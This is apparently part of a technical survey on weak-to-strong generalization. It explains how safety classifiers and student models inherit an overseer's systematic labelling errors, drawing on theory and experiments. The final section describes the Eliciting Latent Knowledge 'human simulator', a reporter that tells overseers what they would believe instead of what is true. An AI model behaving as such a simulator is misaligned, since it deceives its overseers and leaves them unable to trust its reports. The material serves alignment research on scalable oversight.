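The identity needs an extra term for ridge regression, since the penalty shrinks the truth as well as the error. In the example with B's labels and harm prominent, the missed truth and captured error add up to 0.37, but the squared risk is 0.47. B's labels and the penalty both understate harm, so their effects compound. An overseer who overstated harm would partly cancel the shrinkage. Li and Cai warn that leaving this term out can give the wrong answer about whether the student beats its supervisor.

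Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the penalties of both models. Their supervisor is itself a ridge regression, trained on noisy labels, and the student learns from its predictions using the same features, all equally prominent. The best penalty for the supervisor is

λ* = σ²·d/n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in its labels, d the number of features and n the number of its training examples. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above λ*, the student can never do better. If it is below, the supervisor has overfitted its own labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can undo some of the damage. A student with more examples than features needs only a small penalty. One with more features than examples needs a penalty within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

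This kind of correction would not help with B. When all features are equally prominent, a penalty shrinks harm and wording by the same factor, so wording still determines the verdict. But Moniri and Hassani also consider a student whose penalty falls less heavily on the directions that matter for the task. This student can outperform even a supervisor with the best uniform penalty, and they suggest that better pretraining could give a student this advantage. In the example above, such a student would have features that represent harm more prominently than wording.

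In a 2025 study of networks with random first-layer weights, Medvedev and colleagues found that a student much wider than its supervisor has to stop training early to outperform it.

### Misfit as a measure of improvement

Much of this theory responds to an experiment that OpenAI researchers published in 2023, in which GPT-4 learned from the labels of a much weaker model and made fewer mistakes than that model. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained such improvements by the student's misfit, its remaining squared error on the supervisor's labels after training. They proved that

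student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where both errors are mean squared distances from the truth.

The proof is geometric and assumes that the set of functions the student could learn is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The student is the point in this set closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly towards the truth. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

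Supervisor B's error is 0.61. A student whose features record only harm cannot reproduce 0.5v, so its misfit is 0.25. Subtracting the misfit from B's error leaves 0.36, as in the first table. A student whose features also record wording can reproduce B's average label exactly, so its misfit and its improvement are both zero.

The theorem requires features that can express the truth. If they can't, the misfit may be correct information that the student failed to learn. With B's labels, a student that records only wording has a misfit of 0.16, but its error is 0.64 higher than B's. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped the two models so that the more capable one supervised the weaker. The misfit then matched the student's loss in accuracy. So when a probe disagrees with its overseer, a developer can't tell from the disagreement alone which is right.

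If the features miss a share ε of the truth, the guarantee weakens by a term of order √ε. Missing 1% therefore weakens the guarantee by an amount on the order of 0.1, nearly half the gain of 0.25 in the example.

In experiments that predicted properties of molecules, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's improvement over its supervisor closely matched the misfit between them. They then trained one student on each of eight supervisors' predictions of how readily molecules dissolve in fats. The student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was lowest also had the lowest true error, 1.07, compared with 1.12 to 1.24 for the others. Choosing among safety probes this way would require some correct labels to estimate each overseer's true error.

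Most safety probes use logistic loss, which these results don't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy, but only for an unusual way of training. Ordinary training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how two probability distributions differ) from the labels to the student's predictions. The extended theorem needs the divergence in the opposite direction, which gives different results because the measure is not symmetric. The outputs of a single logistic head also don't form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju averaged many heads, 100 in some experiments.

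The choice of loss can decide whether a probe repeats a mistake. Take an overseer who misses 60% of polite harmful messages and is otherwise always right. The average label is

−0.3 + 0.7u + 0.3v + 0.3uv.

The product uv indicates whether the wording fits the content. If the features include harm and wording but not this product, a student trained with squared loss drops the last term. It then scores polite harmful messages at +0.1 and classifies every message correctly, even though most of the labels on the polite harmful ones were wrong. If the features also include uv, the student scores these messages at −0.2 and misses all of them.

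With logistic loss and no penalty, the student misses these messages even without the product. A logistic output flattens out near 0 and 1, so a large weight on wording can lower the scores of polite harmful messages while hardly changing the others. The score for polite harmful messages approaches 40%, the share that the overseer labels correctly. So limited features protect a squared-loss probe from some mistakes that a logistic probe with the same features would copy.

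*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumptions that the student's set is convex and contains the truth. It averages the errors over many imagined training runs of the supervisor, with different data and random choices. The student's average error is then at most the supervisor's average error minus the misfit, plus a term that disappears if the student matches the average of the supervisors that could have produced it. Such a student removes whatever differs between runs, but it keeps a habit like B's if the habit recurs in every run, because the habit is then part of the average.

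### Neighbours with correct labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a supervisor that always gives the same input the same label, right or wrong. Each input has neighbours, such as its paraphrases. If a student gives neighbours the same verdict and is right about a correctly labelled example, it must also be right about that example's mislabelled neighbours of the same class. To copy the wrong labels, it would have to misjudge correctly labelled examples too, which would worsen its fit to the supervisor's labels. Lang and colleagues call the resulting improvement pseudolabel correction.

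It works only if mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a condition known as expansion. If a sufficiently large group makes up a share p of the correctly labelled examples in a class, its neighbours must make up more than c·p of the mislabelled ones. Let α be the share of wrong labels in the class, which must be below one half, m the share of examples on which student and labels disagree, and r the share on which the student does not treat all neighbours alike. Then, if m and r are not too large,

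student's error ≤ m + α(1 − 1.5c) + r·2α/(1 − 2α).

B's labels are wrong for 30% of each class, so α is 0.3. Suppose that c is 0.8 and that neighbours are rewordings, which can turn a crude message into a polite one. If a student ignores wording and disagrees with B only where B is wrong, m is 0.3 and r is 0. The formula guarantees that its error is at most 24%, although it makes no mistakes. A student that judges by wording changes its verdict when a crude message becomes polite, so it fails the condition on r and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. The protection in this example comes from assuming that the student is insensitive to the cue that misleads the overseer.

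An experiment by Lang and colleagues comes close to testing a cue like B's on a language model's features. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The supervisor was a rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a linear classifier trained on these labels, using frozen features from SentenceBERT, a language model further trained to give related sentences similar vectors. The table covers reviews that the rule labelled, and the student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

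| True class | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with the rule | Student's error | Measured expansion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 4% | 0.85 |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 35% | 0.50 |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The bound had predicted this difference, with values of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones.

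With two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so the figures also give a rough estimate of how many of the rule's mistakes the student repeated. If the worst figures all came from the same run, it repeated about one in seven on negative reviews and about three in five on positive ones. On positive reviews, it also introduced slightly more mistakes than it corrected.

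A classifier that only counts words could have reproduced the rule exactly by putting a large weight on each of the two words. SentenceBERT's features made exact copying harder, which helped considerably for one class. For the other class, where the rule made three times as many mistakes, the features gave no overall protection.

### When the overseer is also a model

An AI overseer has its own features, and comparing them with the student's can help predict which of the overseer's mistakes the student will learn. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) analyses this for an overseer and a student that are each a linear head on frozen features. The overseer learns from correct labels, and the student learns from the overseer's predictions on other examples.

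They divide each model's features into principal directions, whose statistics in the training data reflect those of the whole population, and a remainder that behaves almost like separate random noise for each example. Only the principal directions matter for new examples. Let P_w and P_s be approximate projections onto what the weak supervisor and the strong student can express with their principal directions, with weaker directions scaled down by any penalty. If y holds the true labels, the supervisor's error comes from the part it cannot express, (I − P_w)y, where I leaves y unchanged. The student copies the part of this error that it can express. With many examples, the mean squared difference between this student and one trained on true labels approaches

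‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖².

In their example, the truth y is a random number with variance 1, and the supervisor's only principal feature mixes it with an unrelated quantity ζ, also with variance 1. The best supervisor predicts 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its squared error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from understating y and 0.24 from ζ. The student's principal feature is y alone, so the student inherits the 0.16 but not the 0.24. If the student's principal features also recorded ζ, it would inherit all 0.40, just as a probe inherits all of B's 0.61 when its features record wording.

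The student in this example has enough features to fit the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly, including the mistakes. It fits the part of those labels due to ζ using thousands of noisy directions that have almost no effect on new examples. Memorising the training labels is therefore not always harmful for a probe with more features than labels, because the damage comes from errors that lie along principal directions.

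Because the formula depends mainly on the two models' features, Xue and colleagues could use it to rank supervisors without true labels. They tested this on 150 small networks trained on molecules, 22 text-embedding models and 28 language models, with each group supervising a single stronger model. In all three tests, the student's error tended to be larger when its features could express more of what the supervisor's could not. In the test with 28 language models, they trained the whole student model, Qwen-7B, so the pattern appeared even without frozen features. The method needs the supervisor's activations, which nobody has for a human rater. It also attributes all the supervisor's mistakes to gaps in its features, so it does not account for a model that represents harm well but has learned a lenient policy.

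Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, considered errors with a different origin. They assume that both models' features can express the truth almost perfectly, and that the supervisor errs because it learned from only n noisy labels. The student then learns from N of the supervisor's predictions. Let d_w and d_s be the numbers of feature directions that the supervisor and student use, and d_o the overlap between them. The supervisor's error is proportional to d_w/n, and the student's to

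d_o/n + (d_s/N)·(d_w − d_o)/n.

The student keeps the part of the supervisor's error that lies in feature directions they share. The rest acts like random noise, which averages out as the student trains on more of the supervisor's predictions. For example, if d_w is 100, d_s is 50, n is 1,000 and N is 10,000, the supervisor's error is 0.1 times the noise variance. The student's error is about 0.01 times the noise variance if 10 directions overlap, and about 0.05 times if 50 do. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two ways to recognise a make of car. If the supervisor relies on body shape and the student on the logo, the supervisor's mistakes about shape have no consistent relation to the logo, so the student can average them out.

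An overseer's accidental mistakes can thus become systematic for the student. The noise in the supervisor's training labels was random, but after training the supervisor makes the same mistakes on the same input every time. A second supervisor with the same features but different training labels would make different mistakes, so averaging the two would reduce the error. Averaging would not remove a bias that both share, but Dong and colleagues' assumptions rule out such a bias.

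*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) extends this approach to cues that accompany the right answer more or less often in training than in use. It splits each model's error into a part from noisy labels and a part from the cue. The student picks up less of the teacher's error when the two models encode the cue less similarly.

### What language-model features probably let through

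In all these theories, the best case is a student whose features record the truth but not the cue that misled the overseer. When that cue is wording, tone or length, language-model features are unlikely to omit it. Tone and position within a reply both help to predict the next word, so pretraining encourages a model to represent them. Consistent with this, Tsatsos's probes on base models flagged many supposedly benign prompts that sounded harmful. A probe on such features is closer to the student that records both u and v.

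A cue can do damage only if it both affects the overseer and appears in the features. Length seems a minor risk because it had little effect on the AI judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested. Token refusals and dialect are more worrying. They changed some overseers' verdicts considerably, and a language model is unlikely to continue a text well without representing them.

Systematic labelling errors probably pass through the features most easily when the overseer and the student are similar models. Anthropic's biological-weapons probes, for example, take the activations of one Claude model as input and were trained on texts that other Claude models were prompted to write. If those models misunderstood some kind of request because of how they represent it, the probed model may well represent it in the same way. Human raters' mistakes can come from things the text doesn't record, such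 as fatigue, and a probe averages those mistakes away. But raters' reactions to swearing or dialect depend on the text, and self-supervised features offer no particular protection against the resulting errors.

When the features record a cue, whether the classifier learns the overseer's error depends on how strongly the overseer reacts to the cue and how prominent the cue is compared with harm. A developer can estimate the prominence of swearing or length without an overseer, because a program can measure both. The prominence of harm is harder to estimate, because this requires examples whose true labels the developer knows. Fine-tuning the whole network would not avoid the problem. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models overfitted a weaker model's wrong answers in mathematics tasks.

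## Language-model experiments that vary the pattern of errors

If a student model learns only the errors that its features can represent, two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Testing this requires data with known true labels, so that an experimenter can change which labels are wrong while keeping their number fixed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran several such tests at OpenAI on models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their main experiments used only the mistakes of a smaller model, and show how much a student can correct when nobody has designed the errors.

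### A smaller model as overseer

Burns and colleagues trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with true labels and had it label the other half. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, and trained a second copy of the larger model on true labels for comparison. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy)

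PGR is 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor and 1 if the wrong labels did no harm. In the main tests, the students were language models pretrained on raw text and then fine-tuned. On 22 binary text-classification tasks, the students almost always beat their supervisors. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students.

Results were much worse on data for ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies a human rater would prefer. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. Of all the tasks, this one is closest to judging whether a reply is harmful, but its "true" labels were the raters' own choices, so it can't be used to tell whether a student corrected human mistakes.

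Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes on frozen features for some of the text tasks. Fine-tuning was more accurate, but the probes showed the same general pattern of improvement over their supervisors. With true labels, probes averaged 72% and fine-tuned models 82%, so freezing the features reduced accuracy even without labelling errors. In a further test, they fine-tuned a model on the supervisor's labels, froze it, and fitted a new probe with true labels. The new probe reached 78%, more than either a probe on the original features or the fine-tuned model's own output. Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the features, and much of the damage from the wrong labels was in how the last layer combined those features.

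Another probing test used features that were self-supervised in the strict sense, taken from two DINO networks that had learned from images without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The students were linear probes on the frozen DINO features. The table gives the percentage of new images classified correctly.

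| Frozen features | AlexNet | Probe on AlexNet's labels | Probe on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |

Both probes beat AlexNet, but its mistakes lowered accuracy by 10.7 percentage points for the probe on the better features and by only 3.0 for the other. We would expect this if richer features also express more of AlexNet's mistakes, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. It also doesn't compare these mistakes with random errors, which might have lowered accuracy substantially too with only about 40 labels per class.

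### How many mistakes the student repeats

PGR does not reveal how many of the supervisor's mistakes a student inherits, because a student can correct some and add others of its own. For tasks with two answers, we can work out the number from how often the two models agree. If the supervisor's accuracy is p, the student's is q, and they agree on a share a of new examples, then both are wrong on a share

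x = (a + 1 − p − q)/2.

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 75%, and they agree on 85% of examples. Both are then wrong on 20% of examples, so the student repeats two thirds of the supervisor's mistakes. If they agreed on only 75%, the student would repeat half of them, but its PGR would be the same.

Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuned students often agreed with their supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. By the formula, the supervisor then also makes more than half of such a student's mistakes on a two-answer task. Some of these shared mistakes may be on difficult examples, which the student might have got wrong even with true labels.

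In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) separated out the difficult examples. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and fine-tuned the students on 15 of the same text tasks. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, students trained on their labels 82.5%, and students trained on true labels 86.3%. Where the supervisor was wrong but the student trained on true labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. The tasks had two possible answers, so it repeated the supervisor's mistake in the other 28%. Some of these repeated mistakes may reflect chance differences between training runs rather than the supervisor's labels.

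### Errors that a probe can or cannot reproduce

Burns and colleagues' cleanest test of the pattern of errors used only probes, which were logistic regressions on a mid-sized model's activations. The activations were for SciQ, a set of science questions with right or wrong proposed answers. The supervisor could use only the first k activations. They trained it on 10,000 examples with true labels, and it then labelled 13,000 others. The student could use all the activations, so it could reproduce any such supervisor exactly by giving the extra activations zero weight.

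In this test, the student hardly improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor on new examples much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned to repeat many of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The new labels differed from the supervisor's only in which ones were wrong, but the student trained on them did substantially better than its labels.

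In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor's labels had before the flips, so it averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This is close to what Li and Cai's identity predicts, although the identity is for squared loss and these probes used logistic loss.

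The student used features from a language model pretrained on raw text, and it had more of them than its supervisor. Neither advantage helped much when the supervisor's mistakes were a weighted sum of the student's features. But the test is deliberately extreme, since a real overseer's mistakes would rarely match a weighted sum of a probe's features so closely.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

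Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels for each of several text datasets, all with the same error rate as a particular weak model.

| Set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak model | Those the weak model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | Those of the longest texts |
| Shortest prompt | Those of the shortest texts |
| Least confident | Those where a strong model trained on true labels is least sure |
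| Most confidently correct | Those where the same strong model is right and most sure |

The paper doesn't state whether the students were probes or fine-tuned models, but the set-up follows its fine-tuning experiments. PGR varied widely between the sets, so label accuracy alone predicted the student's accuracy poorly.

Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training. Those trained on the weak model's errors often improved at first and then began to learn the errors, and those trained on the longest-prompt errors began to do so much sooner. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps could therefore get a good student from one set of labels and a poor one from another.

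Overseer B leans towards "harmful" for any crude message, which adds a term for wording to the average label. The longest-prompt errors instead reverse the labels of long texts, which affects probes differently. Suppose that 30% of texts are long, that length is unrelated to the truth, and that the true label u is +1 or −1. A probe whose features record u and length separately can't reverse its output for long texts only. Under squared loss, its output is 0.4u, exactly as with A's random errors, so it classifies every text correctly. To copy the errors, it would need a feature that combines u and length, such as their product. A fine-tuned network can learn such a feature, and the students in this test evidently learned the errors easily.

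### How students overfit to systematic errors

The same two phases appeared in the main fine-tuning experiments. On the reward-model task, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Since no example had been repeated, the student must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that applied to new examples, rather than memorising individual wrong labels.

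On the text tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping according to the supervisor's labels gained only about 5 points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes, from theory and experiments with language models, that a strong student should not be trained too much on weak labels.

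Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. They doubt that this would hold for human errors, because a model pretrained on human writing may already be good at predicting what people would say.

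To see what happens when copying is easy, the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same words with "incorrect". The student, which was apparently fine-tuned, could now match the supervisor by repeating one word. Average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 for the original tasks. The text still contained everything the student needed to find the right answer, but the student learned to use the supervisor's verdict instead.

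Burns and colleagues also tried a change to the loss that rewards a student for confident disagreement. It replaces the supervisor's label with the target

(1 − α)·(supervisor's label) + α·(student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1),

where α rises early in training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. The rounding threshold moves so that half of each batch counts as positive. If the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.3 and the student's verdict rounds to 0, the target with α at 0.75 is 0.225. The loss then pushes the student further from the supervisor. For the weakest supervisor and largest student, this raised median PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained this way repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

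The same loss achieved an average PGR of only 0.046 when the prompt included the supervisor's verdict, with large differences between tasks. The loss strengthens the student's existing predictions, so it can correct the errors of an overseer like B only if those predictions depend on content before the loss takes effect. A student whose predictions already depended on wording would become more confident in its mistakes.

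Burns and colleagues ran preliminary tests of several standard remedies, including stronger penalties on large weights, restricting fine-tuning to small changes, and generalised cross-entropy, a loss function designed for data with wrong labels. None of them helped, and neither did requiring the same answer for rephrased inputs, although Lang and colleagues' theory suggests that it could. Burns and colleagues did not tune these methods carefully, so the results don't rule them out.

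### Similar supervisors and students

The theory of overlapping features suggests choosing an overseer whose mistakes differ from those the student would make. Goel and colleagues tested a related idea using only the models' answers. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of two-answer questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

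Goel and colleagues measured similarity before training the students. Across the 12 pairs and 15 tasks, students that were more similar to their supervisors gained less, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between supervisor and student, and controlling for those weakened the correlation to −0.35. This is still in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment did not vary similarity while holding everything else fixed. All the students were fine-tuned, with Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, so the result is only indirect evidence about probes.

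A separate comparison of 130 language models found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. If this trend continues, it will become harder to find a capable AI overseer whose errors differ from those of the model that supplies a probe's features.

### Sparse autoencoder features under random errors

Changing a probe's features might also protect it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few features at a time from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. A probe that needed only a few relevant ones might be less affected by wrong labels.

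Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features help probes withstand labelling errors. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets and activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B, flipping between 0% and 50% of the training labels at random and leaving the test labels correct. They compared a logistic regression on the activations with a probe that used the 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two labelled classes. The autoencoder features gave no meaningful advantage at any error rate.

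Kantamneni and colleagues chose both probes in advance because a developer with corrupted validation labels couldn't reliably pick the better one afterwards. They did not test systematic errors. The autoencoder is attractive against such errors mainly because a developer could read descriptions of its features and remove any that record swearing or tone.

They tried something similar for a different problem, in which the test prompts differed from the training prompts. For three tasks, OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the third appeared to need all eight. Removing features may therefore help against a known cue, but it risks losing information about the truth.

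### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Burns and colleagues' models date from 2023. Later studies have tested other models and other sources of error, and most also find that patterned errors do more damage than random ones.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, came closest to testing whether pretraining helps. They fine-tuned Laya, a pretrained text classifier, and trained a logistic regression that only counts words and short strings of letters, giving both the same wrong labels. The tasks included sorting support messages by topic. Some labels were wrong at random. Others were "confusable", meaning that the correct answer was replaced with the wrong answer that Laya most often confused with it. With correct labels, the two classifiers were about equally accurate, at 86.9% and 85.9%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each lost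 with wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Laya | Word-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 40% random | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| 20% confusable | 7.4 | 10.1 |

At a 20% error rate, Laya lost half as much performance as the word counter when the errors were random, but only about a quarter less when they were confusable. This fits the idea that pretrained features protect mainly against scattered errors. The evidence is limited because Khan and Misri ran Laya only once for each kind of error, and Laya differs from the word counter in more than its pretraining. They also based the confusable errors on Laya's own confusions, which may have made those errors especially easy for Laya to learn.

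Even so, the correct answer was still the majority label. For a question with twelve options, relative signal strength is about 0.78 with 20% random errors and 0.6 with 20% confusable ones. More data should therefore reduce both losses, unlike those caused by B. Wrong labels also lowered Laya's confidence. With 20% random errors, its average confidence was 12 percentage points below its accuracy. That gap would matter for a safety classifier with a high alarm threshold.

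A language model wrote all of Khan and Misri's texts and labels. To see what real disagreement between AI annotators looks like, they had a model from another family label the test items. It disagreed with the original label on 3.5% of them. When it disagreed on multiple-choice questions, it chose the same answer as the artificial confusable errors between a third and just over half of the time, depending on the method of counting. Random choice among the wrong answers would match 27% of the time. With only 33 disagreements on these questions, this is weak evidence that AI annotators' errors follow the confusable pattern.

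*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) studied labels from language models without adding errors to them. Small pretrained classifiers fine-tuned on these labels were less accurate than those trained on reference labels, gave less stable predictions and stopped improving sooner. These problems were worse for complex tasks and rare classes. Filtering the labels and combining several models only partly helped. Harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic, so safety classifiers are likely to have the more severe problems.

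A network can resist random errors without pretraining. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model that learned addition partly from its own answers could correct random mistakes in its training data. Training on its own biased answers did more damage than training on similarly accurate answers with random errors.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59.0%. When they all followed one false rule, it gave the correct one 48.8%, slightly below 50%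 because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. With one simpler false rule, the correct solution still received slightly more probability than the wrong one, so the result may not depend only on whether the errors are consistent.

These models wrote solutions rather than classifying anything, but the result is relevant to how self-supervised features form. Training on text prediction does not automatically favour the truth over a consistent mistake. For example, if the pretraining text often presents a dialect as a sign of aggression, the features may reflect that association before any overseer supplies a label.

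Patterned errors can do more or less harm than random ones, depending on the dataset. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trained classifiers for medical images on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches images with text, and on labels with the same share of random errors. Compared with random errors, BiomedCLIP's errors gave an AUC 0.08 to 0.20 lower on two benchmarks, but 0.027 to 0.044 higher on a set of chest X-rays. The higher AUC may be because errors concentrated on some images leave the remaining labels cleaner, which can help more than an even spread of errors when there are few labels.

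### A comparison that few studies make

A researcher could test whether self-supervised features protect a classifier from systematic errors by giving the same wrong labels to a model trained from scratch, a probe on frozen features and a fine-tuned model. Each would also need a run with correct labels and one with an equal number of random errors. Otherwise, the researcher couldn't tell whether a pretrained model did better because it repeated fewer mistakes or only because its features were better, as with DINOv2 on CIFAR.

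Few studies of language models make this comparison, and few use real human errors. Burns and colleagues used probes and fine-tuned models but did not train a comparable model from scratch. Khan and Misri included a classifier without pretraining but no frozen probe. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) compares frozen and fine-tuned networks on satellite images with realistic labelling errors. The frozen networks lost less accuracy but were less accurate to begin with, and on one dataset, FLAIR-2, every frozen network still ended up worse than its fine-tuned counterpart.

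The choice of errors could also determine the result. An experiment that flipped the labels of only long texts, a pattern that a linear probe may be unable to copy, would overstate how much freezing protects against an overseer like B.

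## When a model represents both the truth and the overseer's mistake

People write many false things, so a language model can predict text better if it represents both how things are and what a given writer probably believes. A probe on such a model's features could learn to report either one. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue that if an overseer makes predictable mistakes, training will favour a classifier that reports what the overseer believes.

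### The human simulator

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond. One network predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. A smaller part, the reporter, reads that network's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter by watching the predicted video and answering the same questions. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The network may well represent the swap, because predicting the video requires information about the fake. But the people see what looks like a diamond, so they label "yes" as the correct answer.

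Training could make the reporter a direct translator, which reports what the network represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers as long as the people are right. When the people are fooled, only the simulator matches the labels, so any systematic error in the labels gives it a lower loss. Even if the labels contain no errors, the two have the same loss, so training could produce either.

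A safety probe is also a reporter, and we can calculate how much a simulator gains with the three overseers from earlier sections. In the table, the "truthful" probe's output depends only on harm, and its confidence is set to 70%, which best fits the labels. The simulator outputs the overseer's label probabilities. The losses are averages per label.

| Overseer | Truthful probe's loss | Simulator's loss | Simulator's wrong verdicts |
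|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0% |
| B | 0.61 | 0.44 | 50% |
| C | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0% |

As Christiano and colleagues argue, training favours the simulator when both B and C are available. But simulating C does no harm at a threshold of one half, because C is right more often than not on every kind of message. So we can use their argument to predict what a probe will learn, but not whether its verdicts will be wrong.

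Christiano and colleagues were mainly worried about future systems that know much more than the people who train them. The simulator they describe has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the world, whereas a model needs only a feature for wording to simulate B, and current models almost certainly have one. A student model may also copy a verdict in its input, as Burns and colleagues' students did when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer.

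In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, the developers of an AI weather reporter can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind against measurements, but they have no measurements of sunshine. An honest system and one that predicts which answers the developers would accept can do equally well in training and then differ on sunshine. The theorem does not show how often training goes wrong, and it does not rule out methods that favour some equally capable systems over others, for example because they are simpler.

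### Simplicity, early layers and easy cases

Simplicity might favour the direct translator, because it only has to find where the network represents the diamond, whereas the simulator has to model how people think. Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a network that represents the world very differently from how people do, perhaps as a vast number of atoms. Translating from such a network could be more complicated than simulating a person.

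With a safety probe, the problem is more basic, because a bias like B's is simple. With 10,000 of B's labels, the simulator's total loss is about 1,700 lower than the truthful probe's. To favour the truthful probe, a complexity penalty would have to add more than that to the simulator's loss for its weight on wording. A penalty that strong would probably also stop the probe from learning less obvious forms of harm.

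Another proposal is to reward a reporter for reading early stages of the network's computation. The network may compute whether a thief has taken the diamond before it computes whether anyone will notice, so a direct translator could stop sooner than a simulator. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a careful thief might first make sure that nobody can notice, in which case the network would compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens. For a probe, this proposal amounts to choosing an early layer. That could backfire with an overseer like B, because a network may detect crude wording in earlier layers than harmful intent.

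Developers could also train only on cases that people find easy and hope that the reporter generalises to hard ones. Suppose a developer keeps only the messages whose wording fits their content, because B labels about 95% of these correctly. Every harmful message that remains is crude and every benign one is polite, so harm and wording predict the labels equally well. If training starts from zero weights or penalises large ones, the probe will classify new messages whose wording and content clash by whichever feature is more prominent. A probe trained on all of B's labels without a penalty would get these messages wrong whichever feature was more prominent, so selecting easy cases helps, but only when harm is the more prominent feature.

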